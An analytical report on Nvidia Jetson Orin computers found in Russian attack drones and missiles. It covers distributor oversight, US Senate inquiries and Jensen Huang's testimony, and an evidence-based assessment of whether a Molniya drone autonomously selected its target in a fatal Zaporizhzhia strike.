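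### What Nvidia knows about its buyers

Nvidia sells many Jetsons through distributors, so it often does not know who uses them. The company treats this as a limit on what anyone can expect of it. Its critics think it has partly chosen not to know, which the Dallas plaintiffs call "willful ignorance".

*NVIDIA Keeps Getting Exposed in Russian Killer Robots*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined seven threads on Nvidia's developer forum about drones that track people. Nvidia employees replied in five, and nobody in any of the threads asked what the drone was for, whom it would follow or where it would fly. The sample is small, the blog is openly hostile to Nvidia, and nothing connects the people who asked for help to Russia. The blog also admits that a malicious user might lie. Still, asking takes almost no effort, and a false answer would leave a record.

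Distributors matter more than the forum because they handle the hardware. A manufacturer can require distributors by contract to keep sales records and let it inspect them. It can then look for common signs of diversion, such as a new trading company that orders hundreds of modules and has no evident use for them. Intel says it holds distributors accountable, and Nvidia threatens to cut off their supply. Both positions imply that a manufacturer has some way of learning what its distributors do.

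*An Nvidia Chip Ended Up in a Russian Missile* (0nlyFacts with Dessy, 2026) asks Nvidia who first bought the batch that included the missile's module, what records the distributor kept, and whether anyone ignored a warning. The newsletter is pseudonymous and adds no evidence of its own, but its questions are good. It also points out that a part can be legal to sell to a robotics laboratory and still need a licence for a Russian military buyer, so calling the Orin "consumer-grade" does not settle what a seller had to check.

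An audit is most likely to catch large orders. If Russia were putting Orins into thousands of Molniyas, the regular orders needed to supply them would probably stand out in a distributor's books. A test programme might need only a few dozen modules, which a buyer could collect from several shops, or second-hand, without any single sale looking odd. The accounts of August 2026 describe the flights over Zaporizhzhia as tests, which supports Nvidia's position on this point, at least for these drones.

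### What a maker can do after the first sale

Nvidia's claim that it "cannot track" a product after selling it can mean either that Nvidia doesn't know where the device is now or that it doesn't know who bought it.

Nvidia's claim that it cannot track its hardware is fair as far as location is concerned. The company has developed software that shows which country a data-centre chip is operating in, and Wccftech reports that customers can choose whether to install it. Critics could cite this as proof that Nvidia can track its hardware when it wants to, but the builders of a Russian drone would not install the software. Even if they did, a Molniya without an antenna could not send its position to Nvidia.

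Nvidia knows which distributors it supplies, and a distributor ordinarily knows whom it has invoiced, so purchase records might help trace the modules. The records may not follow a module past its first resale, and whether a damaged module could be traced to a buyer is a technical question. But even a partial trace would show whether the modules came from one distributor or many. Nvidia does not mention this possibility in its statements.

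Nvidia's promise to act against customers who break export controls also does not cover people who buy used Jetsons from resellers. They are not Nvidia's customers, and the company has little power over them. If most of the modules in Russian weapons are pre-owned, as the company implies, the penalty it threatens would not affect most of the people responsible.

The critics' last argument is financial. Watts hopes that the Dallas suits will both compensate victims and discourage further exports. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia. A company that sells openly saves the expense of checking its buyers, while people in Zaporizhzhia suffer the harm when a module ends up in a Russian drone. If the company had to pay for part of that harm, it would have a financial reason to check more carefully.

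The obvious objection is that damages could be out of proportion to sales. A single $1 million judgment could wipe out the revenue from about 2,500 legitimate sales of Orin Nano 8GB modules at the list price since July 2026. If Nvidia had to pay whenever a module turned up in a weapon, it might stop selling to small buyers altogether, and students and startups would lose a useful product because of the Russian army's decisions. This argument is strong against automatic liability but weaker against liability for negligence, because a company that had inspected its distributors and acted on warnings could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

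Causation would be harder for the families to prove. They would have to show that better checks would probably have kept this computer out of this drone, although Russia might have found another seller or used a different computer. To do that, they would need to know who sold the module and what Nvidia had heard about the seller, but Nvidia and its distributors hold most of those records. Jackson says he has questions he would ask the company under oath. In a US civil case, plaintiffs can usually question the other side under oath and obtain its documents only if the judge first refuses to dismiss the suit.

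## How governments responded

On 3 December 2026, the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a little over three months after Senator Elizabeth Warren had called on him to testify about the Russian drones. The hearing was mainly about the smuggling of Nvidia's data-centre processors to China. By then, Congress's interest in Nvidia had shifted to a scandal about Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence operation.

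### Warren's call for testimony

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded on Monday, 24 August, the day The New York Times published its report. Webull's *Elizabeth Warren Says if Jensen Huang Has Time for $1 Million Mar-a-Lago Dinner* mentions her post on X, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Reports that NVIDIA’s AI Computers Are Powering Moscow’s AI Drones* contains her full text. She said the reports raised serious questions about whether Nvidia was doing what was necessary to keep its technology from adversaries. Since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had found time for an expensive dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, and for a trip to meet President Xi Jinping, she said, "he can find time to testify in front of Congress". She also wanted Congress to pass bipartisan bills to protect America's most advanced technologies.

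The statement did not oblige anyone to do anything. Warren leads the committee's minority party as its ranking member, so she can invite a witness but can't normally compel one to come.

Warren's statement also did not identify the computers or describe how they might have reached Russia, as IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026) pointed out. These omissions are understandable in a reaction written within hours, but they left Nvidia with no specific question to answer. Her phrase "most advanced technologies" does not fit the Orin well, since the smaller versions cost only a few hundred dollars.

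Warren had been trying to get Huang to testify since before the strike. On 4 June she invited him to a public hearing on artificial intelligence a week later. He was to testify about US export controls and Nvidia's business in China, with five minutes to speak before taking senators' questions (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Huang declined, and on 8 June Warren replied that Americans deserved answers in a public forum (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026).

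The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) reports that Warren and other members used the June hearing to call for a markup of bipartisan legislation to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China. In a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Warren did not name the "bipartisan bills" in her August statement, but she most likely meant these or similar ones. If so, she was citing the deaths in Zaporizhzhia in support of bills written for another problem, since a law limited to advanced chips bound for China would not stop a trader from sending a Jetson to Russia.

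Warren had already asked about military AI in July, when, IANS reports, she questioned the Defense Department and eight technology companies, including Nvidia, about contracts to put AI on classified military networks. She complained that the government had said little about safeguards, including those against civilian harm and the misuse of autonomous weapons. But those questions concerned the US military's use of AI. Congress can't set rules for the Russian army, so it can only make the parts harder for Russia to get.

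Protesters questioned Huang in person about Nvidia chips in Russian drones before any senator did so in a hearing. On 21 October, about twenty minutes into his keynote at an Nvidia conference in Berlin, several people stood on chairs holding a banner with the Greenpeace logo, and one asked what he was doing about the chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*, reports that Huang asked security staff to go easy on them. "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote," he said, and resumed his presentation. Little can be inferred from his reply, because a speech is a poor setting for answering questions about distributors' records.

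### The inquiries of November

At the end of October, The New York Times reported that US officials saw Huang as the target of a Chinese intelligence operation. In the following days, Huang acknowledged a close personal relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024, and the Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether it had diverted chips to China.

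In a letter on 11 November, senators from the committees that oversee export controls and foreign relations asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve all records about exports of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China, or to anyone who might divert such chips there (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The three offices were to confirm by 17 November that they had given the necessary orders, and to brief members of Congress on the risks of the suspected operation.

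The senators' preservation request is a modest step. It does not make the government hand over records, but it makes it harder for officials to say later that the records no longer exist. The senators explicitly included the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. They also asked for records on the enforcement of controls on advanced AI chips "and related technology". Officials might read that wording broadly enough to keep files on Jetsons too, but the letter's examples are about Megaspeed, inspections of stock in South-East Asia, and Nvidia's contacts with the administration.

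The senators asked for records of discussions about export controls held before Trump's September meeting with Xi, which took place within weeks of the report on the drones. Those records could still help explain how the modules reached Russia, as they might show whether US officials planned to bring up the resale of American electronics from China to Russia.

A second inquiry began the next day. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's tax and tariff committees, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that they were investigating exports of the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) does not mention Russia or the Jetson. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* describes an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

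In December 2025, Trump approved an arrangement for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, first had to go to the United States for a security review, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them there. The Commerce Department then licensed their re-export to the Chinese buyers. Wyden and Neal argued that the tariff was really a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The Jetsons in Molniya drones involve no such arrangement, so the inquiry by Wyden and Neal has no obvious reason to cover them.

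They also cited press reports that the department had approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. This matters more for the drones because a company that wants to buy H200s has to appear in a licence application, which gives officials a chance to check its address. If they still approved buyers with empty offices, they are unlikely to catch a small trader who buys Jetsons from a distributor. Nvidia could fairly cite this as evidence that even a government has difficulty identifying a false buyer, though its critics could answer that visiting an address is easy.

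The two letters differ on what happened to the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. The senators wrote on 11 November that Commerce had reportedly passed it to the Justice Department, and that the investigation changed after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials. Wyden and Neal wrote that Commerce had suspended the investigation after Nvidia contacted it. Both accounts come from newspaper reports. A Justice Department official said in December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, so the letters are best read as allegations that Congress wanted to examine.

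The difference in scale helps explain why Congress turned to China. At the current list price, $4.8 billion would buy about 12 million Orin Nano 8GB modules. Fifty modules, which might be enough for a test programme like the one over Zaporizhzhia, would cost about $20,000. An export agency that ranks cases by value or computing power would put the drones close to the bottom. Ranking cases by deaths would move the drones up, because investigators have found Jetsons in weapons that Russia is already firing at cities.

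### Huang's resignation and return

Wyden and Neal sent their letter on 12 November.

The resignation complicated Warren's demand that the head of Nvidia explain what the company was doing about its products in Russian weapons. Congress can question a former executive about what he knew and decided, but he can't promise to audit distributors or open the company's sales records. If Huang had stayed away, senators would have needed Kress or a permanent successor to make those commitments, and the new chief executive could have said truthfully that someone else had made the earlier decisions.

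The difficulty ended after eleven days, when NVIDIA announced on 23 November that Huang was back in all three posts. According to Xinhua, the board voted unanimously and said it was confident, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk. Trump publicly called the decision correct.

Huang later told senators that Trump had telephoned him twice while Huang was out of office. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board. The administration was therefore helping Huang return to his job while Democrats in Congress were asking it to preserve its records about him. Its assurance to the board concerned national security in general, and nobody has published what it covered, so it cannot be taken as a finding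 that Nvidia had dealt properly with the modules in Russian weapons.

The scandal led Huang to testify before Congress, which the drones had not done. He had declined to appear in June, when the invitation came from the minority and Warren's subject was China. In December, House investigators questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours, and two days later he testified publicly before the Senate committee. By then Republicans also wanted answers from him. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's Republican chairman, told him that the two parties agreed.

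### The Senate hearing

The main subjects of the hearing, "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", were narrower than its title, which could have covered Russia. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former executive. Scott spoke of stopping advanced chips from going to China. Warren had asked in August for Huang's testimony about "Russia's war machine", but she opened by warning that the Chinese military could use American AI against the United States.

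Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them there or would. He promised to "get to the bottom of" the matter, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*.

His denial covered only restricted chips, China, and what Nvidia believed about its direct customers. Even if it is accurate, it does not address whether a distributor sold a Jetson to someone who sent it to Russia, or whether Nvidia should have known.

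Some of Huang's answers nevertheless bear on the Jetsons. He said that diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers that might be linked to China's military, Huang replied that the users were "not my customers" and that identifying end users was a real problem. Nvidia says something similar about second-hand Jetsons. The argument is stronger for the Jetson, because it is small enough to mail and can change hands several times, while a rented chip stays in a building whose owner Nvidia or its customer can find.

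The senators pressed Huang on how much Nvidia could know. International Business Times UK's *I Counted Every One of Those Chips* (2026) reports that Warren confronted him with an earlier boast to Bloomberg, apparently the words in the headline. The boast does not show that Nvidia could count its Jetsons the same way, because expensive systems in data centres are much easier to count than modules that go to students and hobbyists. Huang also mentioned Nvidia's software for locating its chips and new posts to oversee compliance and national security. The posts could matter for the drones if their holders are also responsible for the Jetson's distributors.

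After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complies with export control law. Several senators were not convinced. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang he did not believe a word Huang said and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Scott had said in his opening statement that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents related, even tangentially, to the matters before the committee.

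The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. He may be a more useful witness on the drones than Huang. BIS is part of his department, so he could say whether it had opened an investigation into the modules, asked Nvidia for its distributors' records, or warned sellers about particular buyers. The committee is calling him about China, so a senator would have to raise the drones.

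### Ukraine's records and the use of sanctions

Ukrainian agencies had done much of their work before the report of 24 August. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, has since updated its War and Sanctions database. By Jackson's count, the Nvidia parts listed there on 13 November came from seven kinds of drone and missile, but the Molniya was not one of them. He includes it in his own list based on reporting by The New York Times.

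HUR may publish only parts that its own staff have examined, and the SBU had the two guidance systems that reporters saw, so the missing entry does not mean that HUR doubts the find. An entry would still be valuable. Any government that wanted to trace the modules in the Molniyas would need details like the marking and date that HUR published for the missile's module, and none are available.

To impose sanctions, governments need to trace the modules to a named seller. Ukraine, the European Union and the United Kingdom can each freeze the assets of a company that supplies Russia's weapons makers and forbid their own citizens and firms to deal with it. Nobody has publicly identified who sold the modules in the Molniyas, so governments can't yet sanction that seller for this strike. The best leads are the two Russian and two Chinese companies that HUR connected with the V2U. Sanctions on them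 would affect the supply of modules for the Molniya only if the same companies were involved, and might have little effect on a Chinese trader with no assets or customers in Europe. The sanctions would still give Nvidia's distributors a clear reason to refuse an order from any of the four.

Russia had not acknowledged the strike by the time of the August reports. It has little reason to help trace the modules, since that would expose its suppliers. China is better placed to help because two of the companies HUR named are Chinese. Their invoices could show where the V2U's electronics came from, and perhaps whether the same seller also supplied the builders of the Molniya.

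## Whether the computer really chose the target

Many people who reacted to the strike assumed that an Nvidia computer had picked the target. That assumption combines three claims: that Russia sent Molniyas carrying Jetson Orin modules against Zaporizhzhia, that the drone that killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy carried one, and that software on the module chose what to hit without a person confirming the choice. There is less evidence for each successive claim, and most of the evidence comes from one newspaper report and the Ukrainian officials who spoke to its reporters.

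Some outlets attributed the finding to Ukraine. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) does so in its headline, and the Norwegian article says that investigators believe they can prove it. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), published the same day, states the finding as fact. The many summaries from late August retell the same New York Times report, so their agreement does not independently confirm the finding.

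### The modules in the Molniyas

Before August, it was a reasonable guess that the new Molniya contained a Jetson Orin. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in the drone Ukraine had recovered.

The New York Times supplied most of the missing evidence. Its reporters photographed a module in each of two wrecks, and Nvidia identified both as Jetson Orins. Nvidia had no reason to give a false confirmation, since the finding embarrassed the company and it could have declined to comment.

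Nvidia could recognise its hardware but could not know which aircraft it came from, so the reporters depended on the officials who showed them the wreckage. Ukraine had already recovered Orins from the V2U, the earlier Russian drone with similar equipment, but it is unlikely that anyone passed off V2U parts as a Molniya's. Ukraine had published the V2U finds more than a year before and would have gained little by relabelling them. According to TechRadar, the Molniya's combination of camera and computer had previously appeared only on the V2U, so one would expect to find an Orin inside. The claim that some of these Molniyas carried Orins is about as solid as a claim about wartime wreckage can be without tests by an outside laboratory, but two photographed modules don't show how many did.

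### The drone that killed three people

The evidence about the fatal drone is mostly testimony. *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, reports that the remains of the drone that killed the three civilians contained a tiny Nvidia computer, whereas The Insider mentions only the wreckage of other Russian drones. According to Meduza, officials said the computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia" was unencrypted. That phrase most naturally means the fatal drone but could also describe another Molniya that hit the city.

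Meduza observed that the New York Times article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. The reason may be ordinary. The drone exploded against a wall, so its computer may have been in pieces, or prosecutors may have been keeping the remains as evidence. Officials who had several wrecks to choose from would naturally show reporters the better-preserved ones. Still, readers have only the officials' word for this claim.

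The flight gives some indirect evidence that the fatal drone carried an Orin. If the other drones in its silent group carried Orins, this one probably did too. But the two photographed modules may have come from a different wave, and a group can be mixed. An army testing an expensive computer might well send along a few plain Molniyas, each flying to fixed coordinates on a simple autopilot, to distract the air defence. Those would also be silent. The fatal drone likely carried an Orin, but the public evidence does not establish it.

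At least one mislabelled picture makes this claim look better documented than it is. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, September 2026) captioned a picture credited to HUR as a chip from a wrecked Russian drone, but linked it to an article about a Russian missile. HUR had announced a month earlier that it had found an Orin in the S-71M cruise missile, so the picture most likely shows that module. Neither the picture nor its wrong caption is evidence of whether the fatal drone had an Orin.

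### Whether anyone could have confirmed the target

A person can confirm a drone's target in flight only over a communications link. The evidence that these drones had no such link is fairly good, and it doesn't depend on who made the computer.

Investigators found no control antennas on the Molniyas they examined. An explosion could have torn an antenna off one drone, but several of the Molniyas came down largely intact. The drones' radio silence also suggests that no pilot was controlling them. A drone could in theory receive commands without transmitting, but it would still need an antenna, and its pilot would have to watch the attack through another camera because the drone would send no video.

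A pilot could have steered the drones through an optical fibre, but the reported evidence points against it. A fibre would explain the camera, the missing antennas and the radio silence. At least one Molniya has flown this way, and Zaporizhzhia's distance from the front does not rule it out. However, a fibre-guided drone carries a spool and leaves a long thread behind it. Press accounts of the wreckage mention neither, and investigators checking whether a drone had a pilot are unlikely to have overlooked them. A pilot who could see the ground through the fibre would also have little use for stored images of the terrain.

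A less obvious possibility is that an operator could reach the drones over the mobile phone network. The V2U used a mobile data link, and a modem's antenna can be a small strip inside the casing. In a city full of phones, the modem's transmissions would be harder to pick out than an ordinary drone's video signal. Again, though, examiners should have found any modem in an intact drone. It is therefore very likely that nobody could confirm or cancel the target once these drones were in flight.

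### An aim point fixed before launch

It is still unclear whether a person or the software chose the target. A gas station does not move, and aerial or satellite pictures can show where its tanks are, so an operator could have marked an exact spot on a stored picture before take-off. The drone could then have steered to that spot by comparing its camera images with the stored ones. In that case, a person would have chosen the target and the software would only have steered, though the weapon would be just as hard to jam and just as dangerous to people nearby.

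The table compares the finds with what one would expect under each explanation.

| Find | Pilot with a radio link | Aim point fixed before launch | Software selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Expected | Expected, for navigation | Expected |
| Jetson Orin | Useful for locking on to a target | Useful for comparing images | Expected |
| No control antenna | Hard to explain | Expected | Expected |
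| No radio signals | Hard to explain | Expected | Expected |
| Stored terrain images | Not needed | Expected | Useful for reaching the area |
| Code listing kinds of target | Not needed | Not needed | Expected |

Only the code determines whether the computer steers to a fixed aim point or selects targets autonomously. The module by itself is weak proof of autonomous targeting, since terminal guidance can use the same hardware, though Staples quotes the think-tank researcher Kateryna Bondar as calling it "the best proof" that Russia is actively testing the capability. It is much stronger proof together with the missing antennas, because a drone that cannot receive a pilot's choice of target has no use for ordinary terminal guidance. But the drone could still be using the chip to navigate, so the list of targets is better proof than the chip.

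Meduza attributes this interpretation of the list to Ukrainian experts, who are well placed to understand such code because Ukraine develops similar systems. They also have an interest in the result, since Ukraine wants tighter controls on electronics and more help with air defence, and a drone that chooses its own targets gets more attention than one with a good autopilot. That interest makes a second opinion desirable, but it is hardly grounds to suspect them of inventing the code.

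The Insider reports that the Molniya's system had learned to recognise propane tanks. Developers often start from a ready-made object detector that comes with its own list of objects, and if the investigators had found only such a list, it would show very little. But the standard version of YOLOv8, for example, recognises 80 everyday kinds of object, including cars and people, and propane tanks are not among them. Somebody must therefore have collected or generated pictures of propane tanks to train the system, and it is hard to see why they would do so for a drone that never looked for one.

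The public evidence also allows for a middle case, in which an operator chose a particular tank before launch and the software only found it again. Navigation by stored images can leave a drone some way off its intended spot, and the detector may have been used only to correct the last stretch. At a station with one tank, this would look the same from outside as autonomous selection.

The drone hit a building before it reached the station. If the building stood between the camera and the tanks, the software may not have detected a tank yet. Gizmodo and Staples state that the drone was aiming for the propane tanks, while dev.ua calls them only the likely target. The identification of the tanks as the target may well be based on what the software could recognise, rather than on a record of what it had selected on 6 July. The evidence best supports the conclusion that Russia launched a drone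 designed to pick its own aim point, that nobody could call it back, and that it killed three people on the way. It is uncertain whether the drone had already picked a target when it hit the building. This matters for the claim that a machine chose a target, but it makes little difference to the responsibility of the people who launched the drone.

### What an outside examination could settle

Autonomous drones are difficult to investigate. A piloted drone sends video that the other side can intercept, and its operators may keep logs. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a drone without a link to an operator may leave neither. He expects this to make violations of the law of war harder to verify and easier to deny. The Molniyas are an exception because their storage happened to be unencrypted.

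An outside laboratory would first need to show that the computer came from the drone used in the fatal strike. It would need photographs of the drone's wreckage where it fell, a record of everyone who had handled the wreckage since, and any surviving markings on the module. It would also need an exact copy of the computer's storage, along with a hash, a short code computed from all the data. Any later change to the copy would change the hash, so other laboratories could check that they were examining the same data.

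The laboratory could then run the software on an Orin of the same type and show it a simulated approach to a gas station. The telling experiment would be to move the tanks in the simulated picture while leaving everything else in place:

- If the software steers towards the tanks' new position, it is finding its target in the camera image.
- If it steers towards the old position, somebody fixed the aim point in advance.
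- If it follows a tank only when the tank stays close to the marked spot, the system combines the two.

The same set-up could show how the software chooses between a tank and a fuel pump, and what it does when people stand beside them or when it finds no target. An intact module from another Molniya would be enough for these tests if it had the same software.

Only a log from the fatal flight could show whether the software had selected an object before the crash, and there may not be one. Developers who don't expect to recover the drone have little reason to make it keep records, although they might have left logging on from earlier trials.

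Ukraine has a fair reason not to publish the code. The Russians already have it, but they don't know which weaknesses the Ukrainians have found in it, and those weaknesses may help Ukraine hide tanks from the detector. A foreign laboratory could examine the code in confidence and publish only its conclusions.

Ukraine could also look for evidence in the damage it has already recorded, because some station owners have removed their gas tanks. A drone that relied on old pictures would tend to hit where the tanks used to stand, while one that relied on a detector would turn towards a pump or miss. This comparison would need a fair number of strikes that investigators could confidently attribute to autonomous Molniyas, and there may not have been enough.

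### "Fully autonomous"

Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, people made most of the decisions, as the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi notes. Bondar's phrase "fully autonomous targeting" is defensible if it means only the choice of the exact point of impact. "Fully autonomous drone" is misleading because it suggests that the machine searched for something to attack.

In the published reconstruction, people selected a gas station as the target, and the drone never reached it. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, instead states that the drone independently selected and struck the station.

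The software could probably choose only among the objects on one forecourt, but this still meant that nobody who could see who was there made the final decision.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has reportedly given software much more freedom than this. On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* published an account of a Ukrainian test two years earlier (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten small four-rotor drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Mako's article in August places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and adds that the drones cut their communications link before searching for targets, in what the report called "Terminator mode".

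The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." He added that the drone would kill everything it saw.

In Kokhanovskyy's account of the Ukrainian test, people set an area and the software could attack whatever it found there, including soldiers. At Zaporizhzhia, people chose a particular station and the software reportedly looked for equipment. The Ukrainian test is therefore closer to what most readers will understand by "fully autonomous", but it is harder to check because it depends on one man's description, which Ukraine has not confirmed. If the drones sent back no video, the number of dead must come from another source, such as a second drone watching from above. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the victims have been named, reporters have seen the hardware,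 and a laboratory could still examine the software.

More recently, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister (not Ivan Fedorov, who heads the Zaporizhzhia administration), said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those attacks had been reported, according to Meduza. Officially, according to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. The two positions are compatible only if testing a weapon on the enemy does not count as fielding it. Russia could describe its flights over Zaporizhzhia as tests too. The most important difference is that the Russian target was a gas station in a city, where an attacker should expect to find civilians however the drone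 chooses its aim point.

### What it was the first of

Bondar limited her claim of a "first" in three ways: the case was documented, the drone was Russian and the dead were civilians. Other accounts dropped some of these limits. Ruberry kept "Russian" but left out "civilian". The Daily Wire, which cited Bondar on the Nvidia module, called the strike the first time any drone with fully autonomous AI targeting had killed civilians. Staples went furthest, suggesting that nobody had documented any fully autonomous weapon, Russian or Ukrainian, picking its own target earlier in the war.

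If Kokhanovskyy's test happened as he describes, it would be an earlier case of a weapon choosing its own target and the first known killing of this kind in the war. It would not affect Bondar's claim, because the drones were Ukrainian and the dead were soldiers. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), from the same OECD database, calls the test "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat, but "reported" would be more accurate because the event has only one source.

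Earlier Russian attacks challenge Bondar more directly. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) states that the V2U had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. The entry is from September 2025, more than nine months before the deaths at the gas station. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that the Geran-4, a drone introduced in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own. Either drone could have killed civilians before July without anyone proving how it selected them.

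The Insider, however, writes that nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests of independent targeting. The OECD entry mentions harm at the markets but no deaths. Pilots chose the targets for some V2Us, so an attack by a V2U does not show that software picked the people it hit. To disprove Bondar's claim, someone would have to connect an earlier death to a particular drone and show, from its software or its lack of a control link, that no person had confirmed the target.

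## Earlier finds of Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

In March 2023, more than three years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainians took apart a captured Russian Lancet drone and found a Jetson TX2, an older Jetson model than the Orin. The later finds that Ukraine described in detail were Orins. There is good evidence that each weapon contained Nvidia hardware, but the hardware's function is less certain, and for the missile it is mostly guesswork.

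| Made public | Weapon | Nvidia hardware | Identified by | Probable role | Confidence in the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Lancet-3 attack drone | Jetson TX2 | Ukrainians who dismantled a captured drone | Recognising and tracking targets for an operator | Moderate |
| 9 June 2025 | V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin in a Leetop A203 computer | HUR | Visual navigation, object recognition, sometimes target selection | High for recognition, lower for selection |
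| 27 June 2025 | Shahed-136 MS001 attack drone | Orin Nano developer kit | HUR | Processing video to guide the drone to a target | Moderate |
| 12 August 2026 | S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Orin NX 16GB | HUR | Possibly terminal guidance | Low |

### The Lancet and other Zala drones

The Lancet-3 is a small attack drone with two sets of X-shaped wings. Its maker, ZALA Aero, is part of the Kalashnikov group. Two soldiers launch it from a catapult, and an operator controls it from up to about 40 kilometres away. The warhead weighs only one to three kilograms, but Lancets have destroyed or damaged Western-supplied armoured vehicles and artillery.

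*Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's study for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, identified the drone's main parts from published pictures and reports. Besides the Jetson TX2, he listed a Czech motor and a Swiss satellite navigation module. He writes in his summary that the Jetson lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously, but later writes only that the Lancet is "purported" to have such abilities, and that Russian designers could program the module to spot possible targets and pass them to the operator.

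The more modest description has better support. When Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP (2024), added Lancet parts to the state database of foreign components, it described the Lancet as a drone that tracks a target and attacks on the operator's command. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russia first used machine vision in the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023, and that such drones still needed people to tell targets apart. The captured Lancet with the TX2 was older than that, so the hardware may have been in service before the software was ready.

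HUR reported on the Lancet again in March 2026, three years after the first find, when debris from one turned up in the centre of Kyiv. The agency said that an operator still guided the drone in real time, but that Russia was trying to add autonomous guidance with equipment built on Nvidia Jetson, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (2026).

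A second Russian drone maker, Albatross, also wanted Jetsons. The company makes the M5 reconnaissance drone, and Faragasso cites its website, which describes an onboard analysis module built on a Jetson.

The TX2 is weak evidence that Nvidia products were still reaching Russia in 2023. Nvidia released it in 2017 and sold directly to Russia until 2022, so ZALA Aero could have bought its modules legally before the full-scale invasion, or from someone who had. But the find showed that a Russian weapons maker considered a Jetson worth putting in a single-use drone.

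### The V2U

HUR (also called GUR or Defence Intelligence of Ukraine in English) published its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025, when Russia was using the drone mainly in the Sumy region. SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel components* dates the drone's first use to February 2025 and reports a marked increase from May.

The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and carries up to 3.5 kilograms. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it cruises at 60 kilometres per hour for up to an hour, so it can fly about 60 kilometres one way in still air.

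Its computer is a Leetop A203 containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin. (Tom's Hardware calls the board an A603, but HUR, which examined the drone, calls it an A203.) Leetop is a Chinese company that builds small computers around Nvidia modules. Somebody had to obtain the Orin from Nvidia's supply chain and combine it with Leetop's hardware before the drone's builders installed it. The builders may have bought the finished computer without dealing with a seller of Nvidia modules.

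HUR found only one GPS module in the drone and inferred that Russia was moving away from satellite navigation because Ukraine jams it so effectively. Small drones commonly carry a single receiver, so this alone is weak evidence. HUR also believed that the drone navigated by its camera, which would explain how it could operate with only one GPS module.

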